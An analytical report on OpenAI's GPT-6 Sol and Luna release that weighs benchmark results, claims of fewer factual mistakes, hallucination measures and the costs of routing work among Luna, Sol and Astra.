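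The frontier is based only on cost and average score. A developer who needs fast answers, or whose work resembles one of the tests much more than the others, may reasonably choose a model that isn't on it. The frontier also moves whenever a company changes its prices, even without a new model. By 17 November, OpenAI held most of the frontier and Anthropic and Meta held the rest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The newest Sol, GPT-6.2, matched the original Astra's score at about 15% of Astra's cost per task.

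## Benchmark scores: how much more capable the models are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a method for marking the answers, for comparing models. OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Sol on five benchmarks of office work, programming and computer use. The headline comparisons were usually with a Claude model from Anthropic.

GPT-6 Sol scored a few points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam and FrontierCode, probably higher on AutomationBench, and lower on DeepSWE and OSWorld. The most useful GPT-5.6 Sol scores for this comparison come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra, nineteen days before GPT-6 Sol's release, which listed the best scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the same five tests.

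The GPT-6 Sol column below gives the launch results relayed in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*. The other columns give each model's best score at any effort setting.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol (effort) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench | above Opus 5 (xhigh) | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 56.4% (max) | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
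| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | level with Claude Fable 5.1 at xhigh | 60.6% | 63.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8% (max) | 72.7% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | 60.5% (xhigh) | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |

### Office work

AutomationBench, from Zapier, whose software connects business applications, tests models on business workflows that run across 47 tools. GPT-6 Sol at xhigh effort outscored Opus 5 at max effort, at 9% of the cost per task. This is OpenAI's best result against a rival, because Opus 5 was at its highest effort setting and GPT-6 Sol was not.

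If Opus 5 scored its 26.9% at max effort, GPT-6 Sol scored higher than that, which puts it more than 8.8 points above the 18.1% that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in posts collected in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, Zapier's Wade Foster gives GPT-5.6 Sol 28.8%, even though his figure for Astra, 41.4%, matches OpenAI's. If Foster's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is right, that model was already ahead of Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol could have beaten Opus 5 without improving on GPT-5.6 Sol.

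OpenAI had published the same 18.1% in July, so it probably reused that result. Zapier may have retested the model or revised the benchmark since then. The dispute affects only the size of the gain between generations, not GPT-6 Sol's cost advantage over Opus 5.

Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional workflows from 55 fields. RDI, a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, built it with more than 300 specialists, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. GPT-6 Sol at max effort scored 56.4%, just above Opus 5's best score of 55.5%, and cost 60% less per task.

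The gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.8 or 3.7 points, depending on which of two published scores for the older model is correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the post that accompanied general release in July, gives 53.6% in its text and 52.7% in its table. Scores on this test have also changed by more than that without a new model. OpenAI listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 40.5% in July and 48.7% in September. A change in the tasks, the marking or the software around the model could explain that increase, and could also account for a 3-point gain.

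GPT-6 Sol's score of 56.4% is presumably an average that includes credit for partly completed work, so it is not the share of jobs the model finished. The benchmark's own leaderboard counts only tasks a model passes, and The Executive Brief found GPT-5.5 there at 24.0% and Fable 5 at 22.0%. OpenAI's July figures for the same two models were 46.9% and 40.5%. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists a pass rate of 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with OpenAI's 53.6%. If the ratio of pass rate to OpenAI's score is similar for GPT-6 Sol, it completed about a third of the jobs.

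### Programming

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Sol improved substantially over GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCode and matched Claude Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort for much less money. Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of models. When OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode, it added an instruction asking for "clean, mergeable code", meaning code that a project's maintainers would accept, so the test probably rewards tidiness as well as working programs.

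GPT-6 Sol likely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 3 points at most. Fable 5.1's best scores were 63.6% on the Extended part of the test and 50.9% on the Main part, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were 60.6% and 47.5%. If Fable 5.1 did better at max effort than at xhigh, GPT-6 Sol matched a score below Fable 5.1's best and gained less. Three points is a useful gain on a hard programming test, but "substantially" somewhat overstates it.

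DeepSWE contains long engineering jobs in real codebases. GPT-6 Sol at max effort scored 68.8%, and OpenAI compared this with Claude Fable 5's best score of 69.9%, which cost about five times as much per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 72.7%, 3.9 points higher than its successor. GPT-5.6 Terra, the tier below GPT-5.6 Sol, had also scored higher than GPT-6 Sol, at 69.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 67.2%, and by September its tokens cost about a tenth as much as GPT-6 Sol's.

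A developer who used the previous Sol for this kind of work therefore had reason to hesitate before switching to GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's comparison is accurate, and the saving relative to Fable 5 is large. But the DeepSWE results don't show that GPT-6 Sol performs better than its predecessor, and GPT-5.6 Luna looks like the better bargain.

### Computer use

In OSWorld 2.0, a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Sol at xhigh effort scored 60.5% on the offline set, compared with 60.3% for Opus 5 at medium effort, and cost roughly 80% less per task.

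The offline set is the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access, so a score on it isn't comparable with a score on the full test. OpenAI's July figure of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol isn't labelled offline and probably comes from the full test. Its September figure of 65.7% comes from the offline set, in a version dated 8 August that gives credit for partly completed tasks. If OpenAI used the same version and marking nineteen days later, GPT-6 Sol scored 5.2 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol.

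The effort setting could account for some of that difference. The 65.7% is GPT-5.6 Sol's best result at any setting, and GPT-6 Sol might have scored higher at max than it did at xhigh. It would need more than 5 extra points to pass GPT-5.6 Sol.

Effort matters even more to the comparison with Opus 5, which scored 60.3% at medium effort but 70.2% at its best setting, almost 10 points above GPT-6 Sol's published result. OpenAI seems to have looked for settings at which the two models scored about the same and then compared their costs. That is a reasonable way to show a saving, and a developer satisfied with 60% would pay much less with GPT-6 Sol, though someone who needs the best result would still choose Opus 5 over GPT-6 Sol.

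The lead of 0.2 points is also far too small to show that one model is better. On a test with *n* pass-or-fail tasks and a true success rate *p*, the standard error of a score (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error is 4.9 points with 100 tasks and 1.5 points with 1,000. Partial credit usually reduces the variation somewhat, and running both models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but neither would make a 0.2-point lead meaningful.

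### The choice of rivals

OpenAI used three Claude models as its main comparisons: Opus 5 on AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld, Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, and Fable 5 on DeepSWE. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than Opus 5 on two benchmarks where OpenAI's main comparison was with a Fable model. It trailed Opus 5 by 4.9 points on DeepSWE, and it also trailed on the Main part of FrontierCode, where Opus 5's best score was 53.4% and Fable 5.1's was 50.9%.

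The choices don't all favour OpenAI. On DeepSWE, it reported a narrow loss to Fable 5 when it could have reported a narrow win over the newer Fable 5.1, which had scored only 67.4%.

Anthropic had also replaced Opus 5 by the time buyers saw OpenAI's winning results against it on 22 September. Digital Matters reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 about ninety minutes before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI could hardly have run a set of long agent tests in that time, so Opus 5 was the natural model to compare against when it prepared the post.

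GDP.pdf is an outside test made up of questions about long professional documents, which Artificial Analysis added to its index in September. On the GDP.pdf leaderboard in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, GPT-6 Sol scored 26.4%, ahead of Opus 5 at 24% but behind Opus 5.5 at 30.6%.

### Independent results for Sol

GPT-6 Sol scored 48 at max effort on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, one point above GPT-5.6 Sol and five below Astra. This is the fairest overall comparison of the two generations because Artificial Analysis ran both models on the same version of the index at the same effort setting, and did not choose the tests to suit either.

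A one-point difference is close to no change. The firm rounds its published scores to whole numbers, so the true difference between 47 and 48 could be anything from almost zero to almost two points. A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol at the same input and output prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* called those gains "substantial improvements", which is a fair description of the change on this index.

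The result also depends on which tests are in the index. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol equally, at 61. After that month's changes to the tests, Astra led by six points, although neither model had changed. The heavier office and document tasks evidently suited Astra. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol with similar methods, so the new mix of tests may have suited it too. If so, GPT-6 Sol might have scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, or slightly lower, on the older version of the index.

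An average can also stay flat while individual scores rise and fall. GDP.pdf is one of the ten tests in the index, and on Surge AI's leaderboard GPT-6 Sol scored 26.4%, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at max effort. GPT-6 Sol still scored one point higher on the whole index, so it must have done better on other tests.

Some of that 4.3-point fall could be variation between runs. Artificial Analysis measured a 6-point gain on GDP.pdf from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, while Surge AI's scores imply 8.6 points, so two evaluators can differ by 2 or 3 points on the same improvement. The full drop is harder to attribute to chance, especially as GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35% and more than reversed it.

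GPT-6 Sol also appears to have scored about three points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index, which covers writing code, using a command line and working in real codebases. Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.1 Sol three points above GPT-6 Sol and two points below Astra at max effort, which puts GPT-6 Sol five points below Astra. On 3 September, GPT-5.6 Sol was two points below Astra. The comparison assumes that the firm didn't change this index too during the month.

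This matches the fall on DeepSWE, but the effort setting again complicates the comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher on the coding index at xhigh than at max, perhaps because extra thinking led it to overcomplicate some tasks. If GPT-6 Sol behaved the same way, it may have scored about the same at its best setting as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Luna

There is less evidence of Luna's performance. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* reports only one result for it, from OpenAI's internal test of factual mistakes. OpenAI had the baselines for a direct comparison, because in July it had published a full set of scores for GPT-5.6 Luna, including 50.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 14.9% on AutomationBench.

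The day after the launch, Digital Matters argued that capability was flat and that Luna "went backwards". The first claim is based on Sol's one-point gain on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and the second on the same firm's Coding Agent Index, where GPT-6 Luna scored two points lower than GPT-5.6 Luna.

"Flat" fairly describes Sol's result on the general index. The verdict on Luna is too broad, because a small loss in programming is weak evidence of how well it summarises or extracts information, the work OpenAI recommends it for. GDP.pdf, which tests document reading, is closer to that work. GPT-6 Luna scored 23% on it in Surge AI's results, about the same as the 22.7% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Luna in July.

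GPT-6 Luna's score of 23% is high for its price. Luna scored one point below Opus 5 and 3.4 points below GPT-6 Sol, whose tokens cost twenty times as much. It also beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model with off-peak prices of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, by 3.2 points. All the models on this test failed most of the questions, so the result doesn't justify letting Luna read contracts unchecked.

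The gap between Luna and Sol was similarly small on another of Surge AI's leaderboards, where Luna scored 14.9% and Sol 17.1% at max effort. Sol had no real advantage there over Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 16.9% and which Franzen lists at the same token prices.

### A real advance or mainly a price cut?

Franzen wrote on launch day that both models improve on their predecessors in benchmarks. Digital Matters saw the release as a price cut presented as a model launch. For Sol, these two readings are easier to weigh by asking how much capability a developer could have bought for the same money before 22 September.

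The older model closest in token price was GPT-5.6 Terra, which cost the same for input and slightly more for output. The table uses OpenAI's July scores for Terra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Sol | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' Last Exam | 50.4% | 56.4% | +6.0 |
| AutomationBench | 15.2% | above Opus 5's 26.9% | at least +11.7 |
| GDP.pdf | 24.7% | 26.4% | +1.7 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 69.6% | 68.8% | −0.8 |

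The strongest evidence of a real advance is that GPT-6 Sol was clearly better than Terra at long office tasks and about as good at long programming tasks, at about the same token price. The AutomationBench gain may be overstated, because OpenAI's July score for Terra could be out of date in the same way as its score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, Terra was a weak comparison, because Artificial Analysis had found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol at reduced effort was better value than Terra at any setting. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points at its best and by 11.4 points at medium effort, a difference of only 1.7 points. Developers could already have saved a good deal of money by lowering the effort and accepting a slightly lower score.

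The same applies to the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05 per task at max effort. For that amount, GPT-5.6 Sol could have run at a lower setting and probably lost only a few points. The release therefore looks like an impressive saving but only a modest increase in what a fixed budget can achieve.

OpenAI emphasized savings. It wrote that Astra had introduced the new generation of intelligence, and that Sol and Luna would distribute its benefits by "advancing the frontier on cost efficiency". The benchmarks support that description better than they support the claim that the new models outperform the old ones.

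GPT-6 Sol scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks and lower on others, so OpenAI changed the model as well as halving the price. It may have built a smaller model and made up most of the lost ability with better training, but it hasn't disclosed enough to confirm this.

Halving GPT-5.6 Sol's price would have given developers nearly the same Intelligence Index score as GPT-6 Sol for nearly the same money. The older model also scores higher on DeepSWE, GDP.pdf and probably OSWorld. GPT-6 Sol's advantages are a few more points on Agents' Last Exam and FrontierCode, and whatever it gained in factual reliability, where OpenAI reported its largest improvement.

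## Mistakes: the statement that GPT-6 Sol makes half as many

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol makes about half as many factual mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol on one internal test, and comes close to GPT-6 Astra. It built the test from de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and its claim doesn't extend to everyday use.

Some press accounts reported the halving of mistakes as a doubling of accuracy, which is a different claim. If the share of answers with a mistake falls from 40% to 20%, the share without one rises from 60% to 80%, a gain of one third. Halving the mistakes doubles accuracy only if the model starts out wrong two-thirds of the time. OpenAI's claim gives only a ratio, so a fall from 10% to 5% would fit it equally well.

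### How the test works

OpenAI describes the test in its system cards, where it reports a model's safety tests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the conversations come from users of earlier models who flagged factual errors. OpenAI counts how often a new model's answer contains any factual error, and how often it repeats the error the user flagged.

Suppose an older model gave the wrong year for a treaty and the user reported it. If the new model gives the right year but names the wrong signatory, its answer counts as a mistake on the first measure but not on the second.

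A language model with web access grades the answers, as OpenAI explained in an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. That update also gave the percentage of individual claims that were wrong. The Astra card lists only the two measures for whole answers, so "half as many mistakes" probably means half as many answers with at least one error.

An automatic grader also makes mistakes. If it wrongly marked 5% of the error-free answers, a true fall from 40% to 20% in the share of answers with errors would appear as a fall from 43% to 24%, making the improvement look smaller. A bigger worry is that the grader won't mark a tested model's error if it would make the same one. Web access should help it catch many of these errors.

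OpenAI says that the grader has web access but doesn't say whether the tested models do. This matters because a model that can look up a date needs to remember much less.

Results also vary with reasoning effort. OpenAI found that Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was "particularly pronounced at very low latency and reasoning settings", when the model answers quickly with little reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol with similar methods, so its improvement may also be largest at those settings. A developer who already runs GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort could see mistakes fall by less than half.

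### Wrong claims and wrong answers

Halving the number of wrong claims doesn't quite halve the number of answers that contain one. If an answer contains *n* factual claims and each has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 20 claims and a 3% error rate per claim, 46% of answers contain an error. At 1.5% per claim, 26% do, a fall of 43%.

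Shorter answers also reduce the count, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If the model made 16 claims per answer instead of 20, each still with a 3% chance of being wrong, the share of answers with an error would fall from 46% to 39%. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a slightly terser style than its predecessor, which may explain a little of the improvement. It can't explain a halving, which in this example would require fewer than nine claims per answer.

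OpenAI corrects for length on HealthBench, its test of health advice, by deducting points from long answers because they have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. It mentions no such correction in its description of the flagged-conversations test.

### Why OpenAI tests on hard cases

The main reason to use flagged conversations is that mistakes are too rare in ordinary ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many answers from each model:

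*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall in the error rate from 40% to 20% takes about 80 answers per model, compared with about 10,800 for a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Hard cases, where errors are more common, therefore give OpenAI what it calls "a sensitive research signal over time" from far fewer answers.

The drawback is that the test's questions are chosen based on the older models' failures. Suppose two models each make mistakes in 200 out of 10,000 conversations, but only 100 of those conversations overlap. On a test built from the older model's 200 failures, the older model would make 200 mistakes and the newer one 100. The newer model would seem twice as reliable, although the two are equally reliable overall. A test built from the newer model's failures would give the opposite result.

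Chance adds to this effect. Models don't answer identically every time, so the same model would avoid some of the flagged errors on a second try. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Rerunning the older model on the same conversations, instead of counting its original errors, removes this advantage for the newer model, but the conversations still include questions the older model consistently gets wrong.

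How much this favours GPT-6 Sol depends on which model's users supplied the conversations. The cards mention only "prior models". OpenAI was already using this kind of test in July, when the flagged conversations must have come mostly or entirely from models older than GPT-5.6. If it reused those conversations in September, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Sol had a special disadvantage. If it added errors that GPT-5.6 Sol's users had flagged since July, the comparison favours GPT-6 Sol.

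The July results suggest that a newer model doesn't make half as many mistakes just because it is newer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, though it repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. We would expect this pattern if selection accounts for part of the gain, because only the flagged errors are known to be mistakes the older model made. GPT-6 Sol's halving is much larger than the July gain in overall errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

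Flagged conversations also include only the errors that users noticed. A user is more likely to notice a wrong score in last night's match than a wrong dosage or an invented court case, so the test may be a poor measure of the most harmful mistakes.

### From flagged conversations to ordinary use

OpenAI warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use. The percentage improvement can also differ. In the invented example below, 250 of 10,000 ordinary conversations resemble the flagged ones, and the newer model improves only on those.

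| Conversations | Number | Older model's mistakes | Newer model's mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the flagged ones | 250 | 100 (40%) | 50 (20%) |
| All others | 9,750 | 100 (1.0%) | 100 (1.0%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 (2.0%) | 150 (1.5%) |

The newer model makes half as many mistakes in the hard conversations, but the overall rate falls by only a quarter. If it also made 20% fewer mistakes in the other conversations, the overall rate would fall by 35%. To calculate the actual overall reduction, OpenAI would need to know what share of all mistakes occur in conversations like the flagged ones, and how much the model improved in the rest.

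OpenAI's own results show that improvement can vary a lot between sets of questions. In August, OpenAI compared updated ChatGPT versions of the GPT-5.6 models with GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick-answering model they replaced. It tested the models on the flagged conversations, a set of ordinary conversations heavy in facts, and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Luna cut factual errors by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets. GPT-5.6 Sol cut them by about 60% on all three.

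GPT-6 Sol may resemble its predecessor in this respect. If it does, the halving of mistakes on flagged conversations would be a reasonable estimate of the reduction on other factual questions. But even the fact-heavy set isn't a random sample of what people ask ChatGPT.

OpenAI's "deployment simulation" tests models in conditions closer to ordinary use. OpenAI takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and labels the results automatically. In July, OpenAI used it to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. Fabricated facts appear to be among the problems that were more common with GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI said that their overall rate was very low and that its automatic judge was less precise in this category. This is weak evidence of a real increase, but it does show that a model can do better on flagged conversations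 without any visible improvement in ordinary ones.

### Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol

By September, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models. The July version ran in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and the conversational August version ran only in Chat. OpenAI designed the August version partly to get more facts right. OpenAI reported that, on medical, legal and financial questions, this version gave 68% fewer answers with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant.

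OpenAI most likely compared GPT-6 Sol with the July version, because the new model replaced that version in Work and Codex. This is not certain, because the Astra card says that results for older models may come from later versions. If the July version was the baseline, the halving applies to developers and to users of Work and Codex. Chat subscribers were already using the more factual August version when GPT-6 Sol reached them in October, so they probably saw a smaller improvement.

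OpenAI published a separate safety report for that rollout. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, has a section on the flagged-conversations test. OpenAI evidently didn't consider the September result sufficient for Chat.

### AA-Omniscience

At max effort, GPT-6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 60% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis. (GPT-6.1 Sol lowered this to 54% a week later.) A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The figure looks alarming beside OpenAI's claim, but it measures something else:

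hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

GPT-6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 60% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. For the other 40%, it declined to answer or gave only a partial answer. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know something. If GPT-6 Sol answered half of all the questions correctly, it would be wrong on 30% of them, not 60%.

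A model can halve its mistakes without changing this rate at all, as these three invented models show. Each answers 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Newer model that knows more | 70 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Newer model that declines more | 40 | 18 | 42 | 30% |

Both newer models make half as many mistakes as the older one. The one that knows more is clearly more useful, but its hallucination rate is twice the other's. OpenAI's test wouldn't distinguish between them, because its two measures count errors and give no credit for helpful answers, so a model could score perfectly by declining every question.

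GPT-6 Sol's 60% means that it still answers wrongly more often than it declines to answer, which is some evidence that its improvement didn't come mainly from caution. But the figure covers only GPT-6 Sol in September, so on its own it can't show whether the model makes half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol.

AA-Omniscience also tests models under different conditions from those in ChatGPT. Models must answer specialist questions from memory, without web search. In ChatGPT, a model can often search the web, and many of its errors have nothing to do with memory. It may misread an uploaded document or confuse two dates in a source it has just found. More thinking can fix mistakes like these, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

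AA-Omniscience results are therefore most relevant to developers who run a model without search, for example to answer customers' questions quickly and cheaply. It helps them to look at the accuracy and hallucination figures separately, as Artificial Analysis does in version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The index gives accuracy twice the weight, so a model can gain points by improving its accuracy even if its hallucination rate rises slightly.

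### Luna at a hundredth of the cost

OpenAI's one factuality claim about GPT-6 Luna is that, at higher reasoning effort, it matches GPT-5.6 Sol on the flagged-conversations test at about a hundredth of the cost. This is striking for a small model, because OpenAI had noted in July that larger models tend to make fewer factual errors.

The August results give a rough idea of how much Luna had to improve. For every 100 mistakes GPT-5.5 Instant made on the flagged conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna made about 70 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 40. To match GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna would need to make 43% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Luna, an improvement nearly as large as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol. Some of that improvement would come from the higher effort setting. The August figures are also for the Chat versions, so the gap OpenAI measured in September may have been different.

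GPT-6 Luna's prices for input, cached input and output tokens are each one fortieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. For its total cost to be about a hundredth of Sol's, as claimed, Luna must also use only about 40% as many tokens, weighted by price. "About a hundredth" could reasonably mean anything from 1/80 to 1/120, so that percentage could be between 33% and 50%.

Both models read the same question, so nearly all of the saving must come from output. For example, if the conversation is 1,000 tokens long and GPT-5.6 Sol generates 2,000 tokens, including its thinking, Luna would have to answer in 680 tokens, about a third as many.

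| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input (1,000 tokens) | $0.0040 | $0.0001 |
| Output (2,000 and 680 tokens) | $0.0400 | $0.00034 |
| Total | $0.0440 | $0.00044 |
| Total with one web search | $0.0540 | $0.01044 |

OpenAI probably compared Luna at a moderate or high setting with GPT-5.6 Sol at one where it generates a lot of text, since Luna would be unlikely to think harder than GPT-5.6 Sol and still write a third as much. The choice of setting can change the ratio a lot. On Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly eight times as much at max effort as at low effort. If a cheaper setting of GPT-5.6 Sol made about as many mistakes on the flagged conversations, the fair ratio could be closer to a tenth or a twentieth than to a hundredth.

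The ratio also suggests that the models answered without paid web searches, or that OpenAI left out the search fees. In this example, a search costs one cent, over twenty times as much as the rest of Luna's answer. If each model ran one search per question, Luna's answer would cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

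## Dividing work among Luna, Sol and Astra

If Luna answers some questions as well as Sol, a developer who sends everything to Sol overpays for those questions. Routing means choosing which model handles each task. At OpenAI's September prices, good routing can save more than the price cut did, but a cheaper model's mistakes can easily cost more than routing saves.

### OpenAI's advice

OpenAI published its recommendations on 2 October in *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026). The guide names GPT-6.1 Sol, which had replaced GPT-6 Sol by then, but the advice fits what OpenAI had said about GPT-6 Sol at launch. The table draws on two accounts of the guide, *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) and *如何用好GPT-6系列AI模型？* (2026), the latter from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The examples for Sol and Astra come from Franzen.

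| Tier | Recommended for | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | Focused tasks at scale, and repeated everyday work with a clear goal | Extracting invoice fields, classifying requests, writing structured summaries |
| Sol | Complex programming, research and computer use | Building features, reviewing code, debugging, analysing data |
| Astra | The hardest reasoning work | Projects that combine several kinds of media, difficult scientific and mathematical problems |

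OpenAI's *Models* documentation page from the GPT-5.6 period suggested that undecided developers start with Sol, then the flagship. But in October, according to IT之家, OpenAI advised against choosing the strongest model by default, because lighter models are usually faster and cheaper for simple tasks.

The developer still has to decide whether a job is "complex" or "focused", and the length of the prompt or document is a poor guide. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) point out in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that "Is this contract valid?" is four words long but may require legal expertise, while extracting every email address from a long document is easy. They recommend considering the type of task, how much material the model must combine, how tightly the output is constrained and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

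Another approach, suggested by Popular AI (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, is to keep Sol for work it completes reliably and move a job to Astra only if it is difficult or a failure would be expensive. Astra's tokens then cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's. The case for using Sol by default is stronger since the release of GPT-6 Sol, because Astra's tokens now cost five times as much as Sol's and its lead on Artificial Analysis's index is only a point smaller than before.

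### What a split can save

For the same number of tokens, Sol costs 20 times as much as Luna, and Astra costs 100 times as much as Luna. The agent job worked out earlier, with 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, costs 6.3 cents on Luna, $1.26 on Sol and $6.30 on Astra, not counting cache writes. The table shows what 1,000 such jobs would cost.

| How the company divides 1,000 jobs | Total cost |
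| --- | --- |
| All on Astra | $6,300 |
| All on Sol | $1,260 |
| 700 on Luna, 250 on Sol, 50 on Astra | $674 |

The split costs 89% less than sending every job to Astra and 47% less than sending every job to Sol. The 700 Luna jobs account for $44 of the bill. Moving another 100 jobs from Sol to Luna would save $120, and moving 25 from Astra to Sol would save slightly more.

However, hard jobs are often longer, which reduces the saving. If the 50 Astra jobs each used ten times as many tokens as the others, the split would cost $3,509, compared with $9,135 for running everything on Astra, and the saving would drop from 89% to 62%. Elbakoury and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an expensive model's tokens cost 25 times as much as a cheap one's. Sending the expensive model 2% of requests, instead of all of them, cuts the bill by a factor of 16.9 if all requests are equally long,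 but by a factor of 1.46 if that 2% use 100 times as many tokens each.

### Three ways to route

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as sending all invoices to Luna and all code reviews to Sol. This costs nothing to run and makes bills predictable, but it sends easy code reviews to the same model as hard ones.

Before any of the main models answers a request, a classifier (also called a predictive router) estimates whether a cheaper model will be good enough. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) gives two examples: Hybrid LLM, which predicts whether a request needs the stronger model, and RouteLLM, which learns from comparisons between models' answers. According to *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026), RouteLLM's training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

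A cascade sends each request to the cheap model first. A checker then accepts the answer or passes the request to a more expensive model. In FrugalGPT, an early cascade, the checker is a small language model that reads the question and answer and scores the answer's reliability. If the score is too low, the request goes to the next model in a fixed list (*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, 2026). A cascade has more information than the classifier because it can examine an actual answer, but it adds the cost of the cheap model to every request and makes some users wait for two models.

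OpenAI's products mostly support fixed rules. In Codex, a lead agent can hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are further agents with their own instructions. OpenAI lets users choose a model and an effort setting for each sub-agent, either in the request or in a configuration file. *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2* (2026), a post on a practitioner's blog, proposes a layout for GPT-5.6:

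- Sol leads at high effort.
- Terra writes the code at medium effort.
- Luna searches the files at low effort, with permission to read but not to change them.

Users have to set this up, because a sub-agent otherwise uses the lead agent's model and effort. The blog post's subtitle describes the result as a Sol agent that "spawns seven copies of itself". In a forum post, *Issue where ChatGPT Codex sub-agents inherit the parent model*, a user reported assigning Luna to several sub-agents, which ran on Sol anyway and used up the quota almost instantly. This is only one user's diagnosis, but it is a good reason to check which model appears in the usage records.

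ChatGPT Work's Ultra setting, available to eligible accounts on supported models, comes closer to automatic routing. It uses the highest reasoning effort and lets ChatGPT delegate work without being asked. But the same inheritance rule still applies to the sub-agents' models, so Ultra alone doesn't save money.

In the API, developers name a model in each request, so they have to build or buy their own classifier or cascade. The API also has a beta version of multi-agent workflows for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family*.

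### What research says about classifiers and cascades

A classifier can be accurate on average and still save little money. Suppose Luna answers 90% of a company's questions correctly, Sol answers 99%, and the company wants 98%. If the classifier can't tell which questions Luna will get wrong, the company has to send 89% of all its questions to Sol. Elbakoury and colleagues use this example to distinguish calibration, which means that predicted success rates match the real ones, from discrimination, which means telling easy requests from hard ones. A classifier that gives Luna a 90% chance of success on every question is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. At the price ratio between Luna and Sol, it would save the company only 11%.

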